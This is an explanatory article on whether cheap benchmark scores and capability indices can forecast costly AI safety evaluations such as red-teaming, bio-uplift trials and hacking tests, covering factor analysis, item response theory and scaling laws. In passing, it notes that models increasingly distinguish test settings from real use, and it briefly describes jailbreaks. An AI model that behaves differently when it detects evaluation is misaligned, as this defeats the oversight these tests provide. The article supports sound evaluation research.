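# Can cheap behavioral measurements forecast the results of costly AI safety evaluations?

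## What is forecast, and from what

AI safety evaluations test whether an AI model can do, or tends to do, things that could cause serious harm. Developers run them before releasing a model, and government institutes and independent organizations run their own. Most concern help with biological or chemical weapons, attacks on computer systems, and AI research with little human direction. The most informative tests need experts, laboratories or weeks of work, so researchers have looked for ways to forecast their results from a few cheap measurements of the model. The expensive test is the *target evaluation*, and the cheap measurement that replaces or precedes it is the *proxy*.

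### The target evaluations and their costs

In expert red-teaming, specialists act as attackers and try to get the model to do what it should refuse. The usual result is an attack success rate, the share of attempts that work. Dangerous-capability tests give the model problems to solve in a risky field, such as troubleshooting questions for virologists, exercises in breaking into a practice computer system, or research-engineering tasks with a measurable goal. An uplift trial compares how well people perform a dangerous task, or a harmless equivalent, with and without a model's help. In a long agent run, the model works alone with software tools on a task that would take a person many hours.

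The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes practice among the large developers in that industry body and gives rough timings. Comparing a new model with older ones on mostly automated tests takes days. Testing for a skill that experts regard as an obstacle to serious harm takes from a few days to a couple of weeks when the model is near a threshold of concern. Simulating a whole threat scenario with human participants takes so many resources that the Forum doubts developers can do it for every model, and it suggests occasional studies of the state of the technology instead.

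One such simulation, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to METR (2026), an evaluation organization that had a researcher on the project. The trial randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading language models of the time. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, or up to nearly 24,000 person-hours in total, to attempt five laboratory tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four new frontier models came out while the trial ran. Most of the cost was fixed, so adding another model to such a trial is fairly easy. METR reports that skilled staff are scarcer than money.

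A smaller trial costs less but is more likely to miss rare successes. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) suggests including at least 100 people in the group with AI access to detect a success that occurs about 1% of the time. Even with 100 people, the chance of seeing at least one such success is only 63%. Many earlier studies were far smaller. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares uplift studies, including a laboratory study with 8 participants, another with 10, and a trial with 30 experts.

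Uplift studies in AI research are easier to arrange, since participants need only a computer. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up a model-training script with help from one of two Anthropic models. People using the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot compared two models, so it does not measure the gain over working without AI.

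For tests without human participants, computing is the main expense. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that running the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, cost about $40,000 for 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, with one attempt per task. Eight attempts per task, enough to see whether an agent succeeds reliably, would cost about $320,000. The extra attempts are worth the expense because performance on one customer-service benchmark can fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when the agent must succeed on all eight. A single evaluation on PaperBench, which tests whether an agent can replicate twenty machine-learning papers from scratch, costs about $9,500.

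These prices would be tolerable for a single model, but training produces a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at successive stages. Pythia, a family of 16 research models, has 154 checkpoints per model. Testing 154 checkpoints on PaperBench would cost nearly $1.5 million.

Stopping an agent run early can understate what a model is able to do. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has a simulated network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours to break through. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. AISI also estimated one recent model's time horizon on cyber tasks, meaning the length of task, in skilled human time, that the model completes with an 80% success rate. The horizon rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours when the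 budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. AISI is developing methods to forecast the results of large-budget runs from small-budget ones, but lists whether this is possible as an open question.

Comparing models with humans adds further expense because it requires measuring how long skilled people take. When METR (2026) updated its task suite in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

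### The cheap measurements

The most common proxies are standard benchmarks, large sets of questions or tasks that a computer can mark. They are cheap to run but can be expensive to build. METR puts the cost of LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark, at $2.9 million, more than the laboratory trial. Reusing a benchmark saves money with each additional model, but only while the benchmark still separates good models from better ones.

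Benchmarks can also be made much cheaper to run. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes how researchers cut MMLU, a general-knowledge test of about 14,000 questions, to 100 well-chosen ones with an error of about 2%. They chose the questions using item response theory, a statistical model that estimates how difficult each question is and how sharply it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. Question-and-answer benchmarks can be made 100 to 200 times cheaper with almost no change in how models rank, but the best general method for agent tests cuts the cost only by a factor of 2 to 3.5. A shorter version of the same test is therefore often not enough, and the forecaster has to use a different kind of measurement.

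Capability indices combine many benchmark scores into one or a few numbers. Questionnaires ask a model how it would behave or what it is like, as a human personality test does. Short behavioral tests put the model in a brief situation and record what it does, such as whether it agrees with a user who gets a fact wrong. Both questionnaires and behavioral tests can produce a trait score, a number for one behavioral tendency.

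Pretraining loss is the earliest measurement available. It measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before later training turns it into an assistant. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers track perplexity, a closely related measure, on scientific or technical text before ordinary benchmarks become usable. The Forum also acknowledges that nobody can yet reliably predict how much a given benchmark gain will improve real-world capability.

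The biology trial illustrates the difficulty. Hong and colleagues chose models that scored highly on relevant biology benchmarks. One model of that period, OpenAI's o3, had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Yet only four participants with AI access (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five (6.6%) of those with the internet alone. These numbers are too small to exclude a moderate effect in either direction. People with AI access got further on 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and a later pooled analysis estimated a gain of about 1.4-fold on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The benchmark scores may therefore have been a correct sign that the models could help, but a poor guide to how much they would help a novice at a laboratory bench.

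The choice of target matters as much as the choice of proxy. Another study in the comparison of uplift research, using models of roughly the same generation, tested 57 novices on biology tasks at a computer and found that AI access made them 4.16 times as accurate. A proxy that forecast one study's result well would have forecast the other's badly.

### Capability and propensity

Capability is what a model can do when someone prompts and equips it to do its best. Propensity is what it tends to do among the things it can do. GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chatbot model, was capable of writing harmful text but had little propensity to do so in ordinary use, where it usually refused such requests. Users who found a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's training to refuse, got the text anyway.

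Evaluators test capabilities and propensities in opposite ways. To measure a capability, an evaluator pushes for the highest score, using better prompts, more tools and sometimes extra training. Some developers keep versions of a model that seldom refuse, because the score on a biology test doesn't distinguish refusal from ignorance. To measure a propensity, an evaluator leaves the model as users will meet it, places it in many situations and counts how often the behavior appears. That count depends on which situations the evaluator picks, and it reflects real use only if the model behaves the same when nobody is testing it. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that it has become more common for models to tell test settings from real use.

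Many scores mix propensity and capability. As a model learns more facts, it will give more true answers and score higher for truthfulness, even if its honesty doesn't change. A successful red-teaming attack requires the model to comply, which is propensity, and often to have harmful knowledge, which is capability. So there is no general reason to expect a capability index to forecast attack success rates as well as it forecasts scores on a hacking test.

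### Three different forecasts

People who say that a proxy "predicts safety" may mean any of three things. They may mean that it ranks models, so that a developer with ten checkpoints knows which to send to the red team. They may mean that it identifies the situations in which a particular model will do worse. Or they may mean that it estimates how often a failure that testers saw once, or never, will occur among millions of users.

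A proxy can correctly forecast which of two models will fail less often on a test, yet be wrong about which will fail less often in use. Suppose testers give models A and B the same 1,000 tasks, of which 100 involve programming. Model A fails 10 tasks, all of them in programming, and model B fails 30, spread evenly across all the tasks. A proxy that forecast fewer failures for A would be correct, but it would not show that A fails one programming task in ten and nothing else. If customers then use both models for programming half the time, A will fail on 5% of their tasks and B on 3%.

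Knowing where failures happen is not enough to rank models. A short experiment might show that a model refuses less often in long conversations, but if the effect is equally strong in every model, the finding doesn't help in choosing between them.

Rates are also hard to forecast because small tests usually miss rare failures. If a model fails once in 100,000 conversations, a test of 1,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of catching even one failure. At ten million conversations a day, the same model would fail about 100 times a day. If a model passes all 1,000 tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000 at 95% confidence, or 30,000 failures a day at the same volume. Even that bound assumes that the test conversations resemble the real ones.

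### How to judge a forecast

The most common measure of success is the correlation, written *r*, which ranges from −1 to 1. At 1, the proxy and the target rise together along a perfect straight line, and at 0 they have no linear relationship. The square of *r* is the variance explained, the share of the variation between models on the target that the proxy accounts for. A correlation of 0.8 explains 64% of that variation, and one of 0.5 explains 25%.

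Both figures are less useful for forecasting than they sound. If models' attack success rates typically differ from the average by 10 percentage points, always guessing the average will be off by about 10 points. A proxy with a correlation of 0.8 reduces the typical error to 6 points, and one with a correlation of 0.5 reduces it only to 8.7.

Most studies also test few models. With ten models, an observed correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.86. The correlation also depends on the range of models tested. Across a set that runs from tiny models to the best available, a proxy will correlate highly with almost any test of skill, but it may barely separate the five newest models. Noise in the target evaluation further limits how well any proxy can correlate with it. If two repetitions of the evaluation correlate at only 0.5, even a perfect measure of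 the underlying quantity would correlate with the evaluation's results at no more than about 0.7.

A formula can also fit past results closely but forecast new ones badly. With ten models and nine proxies, it is nearly always possible to find weights that reproduce all ten results exactly, even if the proxies are random numbers. Held-out testing guards against this by fitting the formula on, say, 20 models and then forecasting the results of 5 others. Cross-validation repeats this, withholding a different portion of the data each time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses cross-validation to compare ways of estimating time horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. The standard method assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a person needs to complete it. A flexible curve forecast the withheld results better.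 That curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so difficulty rises much less from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

The difficulty of a forecast depends on which models the forecaster withholds when fitting the formula. Models from one company often share data and training methods, so a formula fitted to four of them can easily predict the fifth. Withholding a whole family, or every model released after a certain date, better matches the problem a developer faces with a new system.

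Any result, including a forecast's accuracy, should be compared with a baseline, the score that a trivial method would get. In the original version of one test of airline customer-service agents, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks, so a score of 40% would mean very little. Similarly, if 19 of 20 models pass a target evaluation, a forecaster who predicts "pass" every time is right 95% of the time. But that forecaster's miss rate, the share of models flagged by the target evaluation that the forecast lets through, is 100%.

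## Reducing many test scores to a few capability numbers

A forecaster who gives every benchmark its own weight soon has more weights to estimate than models to estimate them from. The usual remedy is to first replace each model's benchmark scores with one or a few numbers that preserve most of the differences between models. This is possible because benchmark scores tend to rise and fall together. For example, a model that is good at mathematics is usually good at coding too.

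### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) replaces the columns of the table with weighted sums of those columns. The example below shows the scores of four invented models on two tests, followed by the resulting components.

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 40% | −1.26 | −0.63 |
| B | 40% | 20% | −1.26 | 0.63 |
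| C | 60% | 60% | 0.63 | 0 |
| D | 80% | 80% | 1.90 | 0 |

The analyst first puts the tests on a common scale by subtracting the test's average (50) from each score and dividing the result by the test's standard deviation (22.4). A score of 80% becomes 1.34. Each test now has a variance of 1, so the total variance of the two tests is 2.

The first component is the weighted sum with the largest variance when the squared weights must add up to 1. In this table both weights are 0.71, so model D gets 0.71 × 1.34 + 0.71 × 1.34 = 1.90. The component's variance, called its eigenvalue, is 1.8, or 90% of the total variance. The second component must be uncorrelated with the first. Its weights are 0.71 and −0.71, so it measures how much better a model is at mathematics than at coding, and it accounts for the remaining 10%.

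Models A and B have the same score on the first component even though A is better at coding and B is better at mathematics. An analyst who keeps only that component can't tell them apart. If the target evaluation is a hacking exercise, the two models might perform differently because of the discarded 10%.

### Factor analysis, and how many factors to keep

Factor analysis assumes that each test score is the sum of the effects of a few unobserved factors and an error specific to that test. In symbols, *x* = *Lf* + *e*, where *x* is a model's list of scores, *f* its factor values, *L* the loadings (how strongly each factor affects each test) and *e* the errors. The two invented tests correlate at 0.8. If a single factor affects both equally, each has a loading of 0.89, the square root of 0.8. The factor then explains 80% of the variance in each test, and the error accounts for the other 20%.

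*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) points out that PCA amounts to the same model with the errors set to zero. If an awkward answer format lowers some models' scores on one benchmark, PCA treats the drop as a difference in capability.

Kearns tested whether this matters for prediction, using 4,395 openly available models and 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult language and logic puzzles. He hid one subtask at a time, estimated capabilities from the other 18, and used the weaker models' results on the hidden subtask to predict the strongest models' results. The average squared error was 1.16 with a factor model that also accounted for model size, 1.47 with PCA and 3.56 with model size alone. The difference between the factor model and PCA could easily be due to chance, but both had less than half the error of model size alone.

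Both methods can yield nearly as many dimensions as there are tests, so the analyst needs a rule for deciding which are real. One such rule is parallel analysis, which the psychologist John Horn introduced in 1965. The analyst generates many tables of random numbers with the same number of rows and columns as the score table, runs the same analysis on each, and keeps a component of the score table only if its eigenvalue exceeds that of the corresponding component in 95% of the random tables. With only four models and two tests, the cutoff for the first component is about 1.95, so the analyst would discard the invented table's first component, which has an eigenvalue of 1.8.

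Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, applied the rule to 12 benchmarks and 96 model configurations, where a configuration is a model at one reasoning setting. The first eigenvalue was 9.53 out of a possible 12, far above the threshold of 1.79 from random data. The second was 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57, so the rule kept one factor.

The number of factors kept depends on the sample size and the retention rule, so a count of one doesn't mean that models have only one ability. In a larger sample of models, random eigenvalues stay closer to 1, so weaker factors can exceed them. Kearns used thousands of models and kept five factors from the puzzle subtasks alone. Zhu cites an analysis of 60 models on 44 benchmarks that used more lenient criteria and found eight factors.

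### Linking tests that different models took

Standard PCA needs a complete table, and real tables are mostly gaps. Few people run a 2019 model on a new benchmark, or a new model on a benchmark that has become too easy. Item response theory can handle the gaps because it estimates ability and difficulty together. Its two-parameter model gives the probability of a correct answer as

P = sigmoid(*a*(*θ* − *b*)), where sigmoid(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

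Here *θ* (theta) is the test-taker's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is its discrimination, which is how well it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. For an ability of 1, a discrimination of 2 and a difficulty of 0.5, the expression in brackets is 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1, and the probability of a correct answer is about 0.73. For an ability of 0, it is about 0.27. If the discrimination were only 0.5, the two probabilities would be 0.56 and 0.44, and the answer would be much weaker evidence of who is stronger. When ability equals difficulty, the probability is one half, whatever the discrimination.

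A three-parameter version adds a floor for guessing. On a question with four options, the first test-taker's chance would rise from 0.73 to about 0.80.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) comes from a closely related model. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, publishes the index, and Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They replace individual questions with whole benchmarks:

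score = sigmoid(*α*(*C* − *D*)),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* the benchmark's difficulty and *α* the benchmark's slope. They used average scores because question-by-question results are unavailable for many benchmarks. Their data covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks but contained only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the full table. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce those scores, which takes a few seconds.

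The method can compare two models that have no test in common, as long as other models connect them. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1. An old model scores 50% on the easy benchmark and a middle model scores 88%, which puts the middle model 2 units higher, since sigmoid(2) is about 0.88. The middle model scores 50% on the hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty equals the middle model's capability. A new model tested only on the hard benchmark scores 73%, which puts it 1 unit above the middle model and 3 above the old one. An error in either of the middle model's scores would carry over to this comparison. Real data contain many such connections, so the result depends less on any one score, but outside evaluators often test different models with different prompts and tools, which can make their scores less comparable.

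The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged, and so would doubling them all while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. For the published index, Epoch AI rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. An ECI of 140 is therefore halfway between those two models. The scale has no maximum, and scores aren't percentages.

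Epoch AI intends a 10-point gain to represent the same improvement anywhere on the scale. When the index launched, a 5-point gain roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon. A model needs scores on at least four benchmarks to get an ECI. That ECI can shift slightly when Epoch AI adds other models' results, because Epoch AI fits all the scores together.

Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cyber tasks. A model with a general ECI of 155 and a mathematics ECI of 160 does as well at mathematics as a typical model with a general ECI of 160. The cyber index includes many benchmarks that the general index leaves out, so it is the more natural starting point for forecasting a hacking evaluation.

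A single capability number fits most benchmarks reasonably well. Ho and colleagues' model explains 81% of the variance on average for benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% for those with more than 25. Both figures come from scores used to fit the model, so they don't measure how well it predicts new scores. The choice of benchmarks also affects the capability number. Splitting a benchmark into two halves and entering them separately would roughly double its weight.

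### One large dimension and some smaller ones

The case for a single index rests largely on how strongly benchmarks agree. Epoch AI calculated rank correlations, which compare the order in which two benchmarks place the models. The median correlation was 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, 0.79 for pairs from the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. A benchmark therefore typically predicts how models rank on a test from another category almost as well as on one from its own. Some pairs had as few as five models in common, so the individual correlations are rough.

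Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a PCA of the data behind the index. The first component, the general dimension, explained about half the variance, and its listed weights were all positive. The second component was borderline under parallel analysis. It had positive weights on tests of computer use and office work, and negative weights on tests of video understanding, visual physics and very hard mathematics. It was nicknamed "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The five lowest were all from OpenAI.

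Ho and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the errors of their one-number model. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than its general capability predicted, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models scored above their predictions and several Claude models scored below theirs.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on everything, so a developer who improves it improves every skill. In a "contingent" world, the skills are separate, and scores rise together only because developers pay to train all of them. Benchmark data would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI regards Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional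 at advanced mathematics.

If skills are separate, a general index will predict a dangerous skill only while developers keep improving that skill at about the same pace as the others. A company that trained heavily on finding software vulnerabilities, or removed biology texts from its training data, could substantially change its model's dangerous skills without changing the index much.

Earlier studies disagreed about the number of factors. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analyzed 29 models and found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modeling and reasoning. They warned that the result depends on which tasks the analyst includes, and Kearns notes that the fit fell short of the usual standards in social science. In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac tried to divide the results of 591 models into abilities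 taken from a theory of human intelligence, but according to Kearns they couldn't get an acceptable fit. They settled on a general factor that explained about 66% of the variance and a smaller factor for reading, writing and specialized knowledge.

Later analyses of newer models have mostly found a single dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports one factor explaining 75% of the variance among 156 models on 10 benchmarks. But these percentages depend on technical choices. Kearns found that his largest factor explained 72% of the variance shared by the subtasks when he assumed that scores rise in a straight line with ability. When he allowed for an S-shaped relation, its share fell to 41%, and a second factor explained 37%. A similar correction in Zhu's data instead raised the first factor's share from 74.5% to 91.8%.

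To put people and models on the same scale, a 2026 extension of the ECI uses four axes: abstract puzzle-solving, scientific knowledge and reasoning, work as an agent, and older question-answering tests. Most people find abstract visual puzzles easy and graduate-level science questions nearly impossible, while the reverse is true of many models, so a single number can't represent both patterns. The four-axis version predicted withheld scores better than a single axis did. But only 6% of the scores in its table were filled in, and repeated runs produced different axes until the researchers added two assumptions: that experts are at least as good as less skilled people at everything, and that new releases in a model family tend to improve on old ones. Even then, four of ten runs placed the human groups differently.

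Predicting withheld scores is a more practical test of extra dimensions than counting factors. Zhu withheld each of four benchmarks of professional or tool-using work in turn and predicted it from the other 11 benchmarks. A simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variance in the withheld results, and three factors explained 81%. With linear methods, which predicted best, this small gain was unlikely to be due to chance. With methods based on decision trees, which predicted worse overall, the simple average did better than the three factors. The average is therefore hard to beat for a forecaster who has scores for only a few models. The predictors included the other three work benchmarks, so the test was easier than forecasting a new kind of task.

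### How release dates inflate correlations

A wide range of release dates can make unrelated skills look closely related. Suppose four old models score 10% or 20% on mathematics and 10% or 20% on coding, with one model for each combination. Four new models follow the same pattern with scores of 70% and 80%. The correlation between mathematics and coding scores is zero within each generation but 0.97 across all eight models.

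Epoch AI cautions that its correlations between benchmarks depend partly on the range of models each benchmark covers. The results for METR's time horizon run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Fiction.liveBench, which tests understanding of long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can differ more from those of other benchmarks.

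*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) tests how much of the general dimension is due to time. It fits a straight line to each benchmark's scores by release date and analyzes how far each model lies above or below the line. For 19 models on five benchmarks, removing the time trend reduced the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77% and the average correlation between benchmarks from 0.82 to 0.71. Models that were unusually good for their date on one benchmark were usually good for their date on the others too.

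Zhu made the same kind of adjustment with more recent models. Release date explained about half the variance in the first factor. Adjusting for release date reduced that factor's share of the variance common to the benchmarks from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the 95% interval for the change ranged from a 33-point fall to a 5-point rise. It is therefore unclear from these data how much of the general factor is a trend over time.

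Krakauer also looked at separate periods, using four benchmarks. The first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64% among four models from September 2024 onward, when developers began training models to reason at length before answering. This could mean models are becoming more specialized, but Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to establish it.

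Model size can have the same effect as time. Burnell and colleagues found a comprehension factor that correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size, and Kearns argues that such dominant factors are partly proxies for size.

Whether to remove the trend depends on the forecast. The trend contains real progress, as Zhu points out, so someone forecasting whether models in general will cross a danger threshold next year needs to include it. A developer choosing which of several current models to send to the red team needs to remove it to see how well the index separates models of the same generation.

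### Rating the tasks instead of comparing the models

Factors describe differences within a particular group of models on a particular set of tests. The ADeLe Team, a group of evaluation researchers, argue that this makes them a poor basis for predicting new cases. If every model in the group has an ability, or every model lacks it, that ability explains none of the differences between them, and factor analysis will not detect it. The team say that human abilities have a stable enough structure for the method to work, but that each generation of AI models changes the population. They attribute the conflicting counts of one, two and three factors to changing models and narrow selections of tests. They make a similar criticism of the ECI, whose scale depends on which models and benchmarks are in the data.

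The objection is serious for dangerous capabilities, because the most concerning ones may be those that no model has yet. A factor analysis of today's models could not reveal such a capability, however many benchmarks it included.

The team's alternative, ADeLe (annotated demand levels), rates the tasks directly. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents 18 scoring guides. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, five cover fields of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual a question is and how much work it involves. A language model uses the guides to rate each question from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. A puzzle about where a character will look for a marble that somebody moved while she was away might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative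 reasoning. The researchers rated 16,108 questions this way.

They then gave the questions to 15 language models. A model's score for an ability is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, much as in item response theory. The score doesn't depend on how other models performed. If a model's scores on four abilities are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, the forecast is failure because the task demands more of the second ability than the model has.

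For more precise forecasts, the researchers trained a statistical predictor for each model on the demand ratings and the model's past successes and failures. The ADeLe Team report accuracy as AUROC, the probability that the predictor ranks a randomly chosen question the model got right above a randomly chosen one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The predictor for GPT-4o reached 0.88 on new questions from tasks in its training data and 0.85 on tasks absent from that data. Across all 15 models, predictors scored between 0.73 and 0.85 on absent tasks. Microsoft's *ADeLe* describes the method as about 88% accurate on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o, but an AUROC of 0.88 doesn't mean that 88% of the forecasts are correct.

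The ratings also help in choosing a proxy, because they show what a benchmark tests. Zhou and colleagues found that many benchmarks don't cover the full range of difficulty for the abilities they are meant to measure, or depend heavily on other abilities. For instance, a low score on a reasoning test might reflect missing chemistry knowledge, and would then be a poor guide to reasoning in a different field.

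In ADeLe, researchers choose the abilities in advance, so the list doesn't depend on a population of models, but it can miss a skill they didn't include. The first version also has gaps where forecasts would be most useful for safety evaluations. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, which applies ADeLe to newer models, notes that no question rates above level 5, which makes estimates for the strongest models less reliable. The questions are text only, with no tools or long agent runs, and the analysis doesn't include Claude models. The 18 scales measure capability, not propensity, so a profile doesn't show how likely a model is to refuse.

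## From capability scores to dangerous-capability results

To forecast a dangerous-capability result from a capability score, a researcher needs results from some models on both the cheap benchmarks and the expensive test. The researcher fits a curve to those results and uses it to predict a new model's test result from its benchmark scores. The forecast's accuracy depends on how closely results on the expensive test follow general capability, and on how far the new model's capability score lies beyond those used to fit the curve.

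### Observational scaling laws

Ordinary scaling laws predict a model's error from its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. When a developer trains several sizes of one model, the logarithm of the error falls roughly in a straight line as the logarithm of compute rises. Companies use different data and methods, so each model family has its own line, and three to five sizes per family is very little data for fitting one.

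Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, avoided training new models by pooling about 100 public ones. They assumed that a few capabilities, *S*, lie behind a model's scores on simple benchmarks, *B*, and estimated them with principal component analysis:

*B* ≈ *γS*.

Within a family *f*, capabilities rise with the logarithm of training compute, *C*:

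*S* ≈ *θ*<sub>f</sub> log *C* + *ν*<sub>f</sub>.

A family with better data or methods reaches the same capabilities with less compute. The link to the complex task is the same for every family:

logit(*E*) ≈ *βS* + *α*, where logit(*E*) = log(*E*/(1 − *E*)).

*E* is the model's error on the complex task, on a scale from 0 to 1. The logit is the inverse of the sigmoid, so a straight line in logits is an S-shaped curve in scores. Compute doesn't appear in this last equation, so a forecaster can include GPT-4, which has benchmark scores even though OpenAI hasn't disclosed its training compute.

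Ruan and colleagues checked the first two equations on 77 models from 21 families, none yet trained as assistants, using benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and multilingual ability. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variance in benchmark scores, and the first three together explained about 97%. Within each family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, which explained more than 90% of its variance.

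They tested the third equation by fitting it to weaker models and predicting how stronger ones would score. Using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, they accurately predicted GPT-4's scores on AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of tasks that require a series of actions. Programming ability contributed most to the prediction. They also tested skills that seem to appear suddenly once models reach a certain size. On these skills, the scores of models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 already showed the start of a smooth S-curve, which predicted how larger models would do. A well-chosen set of 10 to 20 models reproduced many of the findings from the full set of 100.

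Holding out the strongest models made this a demanding test, but GPT-4 scores only 126 on the ECI, about 40 points below the leading models of autumn 2026. The agent tasks were also ordinary useful work, which every developer wants its models to do well, whereas developers sometimes train models to be worse at dangerous skills.

### From an index score to a probability

The same method works with a single index. Suppose that models with an ECI of 150 complete a hacking exercise 10% of the time and models with an ECI of 160 complete it 50% of the time. The logit of 10% is −2.2 and the logit of 50% is 0, so the slope is 2.2/10, or about 0.22 per index point, and the forecast is

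P = sigmoid(0.22 × (ECI − 160)).

A model at 170 would succeed about 90% of the time. If a model's true index is 160 but the forecaster's estimate is 3 points too low or too high, the forecast will be 34% or 66% instead of 50%. Errors of this size are realistic. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026, an index of 161.1, with a 90% interval from 158.7 to 164.4. If the true index is around 150, the same 3-point errors give forecasts of 5% or 18%. That gap is smaller in percentage points, but the higher forecast is more than three times the lower one.

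The curve is also uncertain, especially when all the available models are weak. Suppose a forecaster tests one model at an index of 140 and another at 150, with 100 attempts each, to predict the success rate of a model at 160. If the model at 150 succeeds 10 times and the model at 140 succeeds once, the forecast is 55%. If the model at 140 instead succeeds three times, which could happen by chance, the curve is flatter and the forecast falls to 29%.

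Models with nearly the same index can also differ on a particular test. In Epoch AI's data, eight model versions with indices between 138.0 and 138.7 scored from 36% to 73% on the OTIS Mock AIME, a set of practice problems for a mathematics competition. Epoch AI used these scores in calculating the index, so a forecaster should expect at least as much variation on a test not used in the index.

### Forecasting agents a year ahead

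Ruan and colleagues' method needs the new model's benchmark scores. A developer that has finished a model can get these before scheduling an expensive evaluation. But a government that wants to know when models will reach a dangerous level of capability has to predict from something it knows in advance, such as the date.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (February 2025) compared six ways to forecast benchmark scores. Each method starts from either training compute or release date, and either predicts the benchmark score directly or first predicts one of two general capability scores. These are the first principal component of the other benchmarks' scores and the chess-style Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two models' answers.

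They used 38 models and six benchmarks covering reasoning, knowledge, mathematics and following instructions. They split the models by date into four groups, fitted each method to the earliest group and predicted the next, then added that group to the data and repeated the process. The table gives the typical error in percentage points for frontier models, meaning those that set a new record when they appeared.

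| General score used in between | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| First principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The best method predicted the first component from the release date, then the benchmark score from that component. Few models set records, so the differences between the better methods may be due to chance. Pimpale and colleagues also predicted benchmark scores for all the models, this time using each model's actual component score, obtained from cheap tests, instead of a forecast of it. The typical error was 6.8 points, less than half the 14.6 points for predictions from the release date alone.

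Pimpale and colleagues used the Elo route for their predictions about agents because nearly every leading model had an Elo rating. They ran 17 models on SWE-bench Verified and on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, using a simple agent program with a limit of 50 messages per task. METR supplied scores for eight models on RE-Bench, which tests machine-learning research. They made separate "low-elicitation" forecasts for the simple agent and "high-elicitation" forecasts for the best published agent programs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the simple program and 62% with the best public one.

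The forecasts for January 2026 were 54% and 87% on SWE-bench Verified and 55% and 66% on Cybench. On RE-Bench, where the best possible average is about 1.67, the low-elicitation forecast was 0.73.

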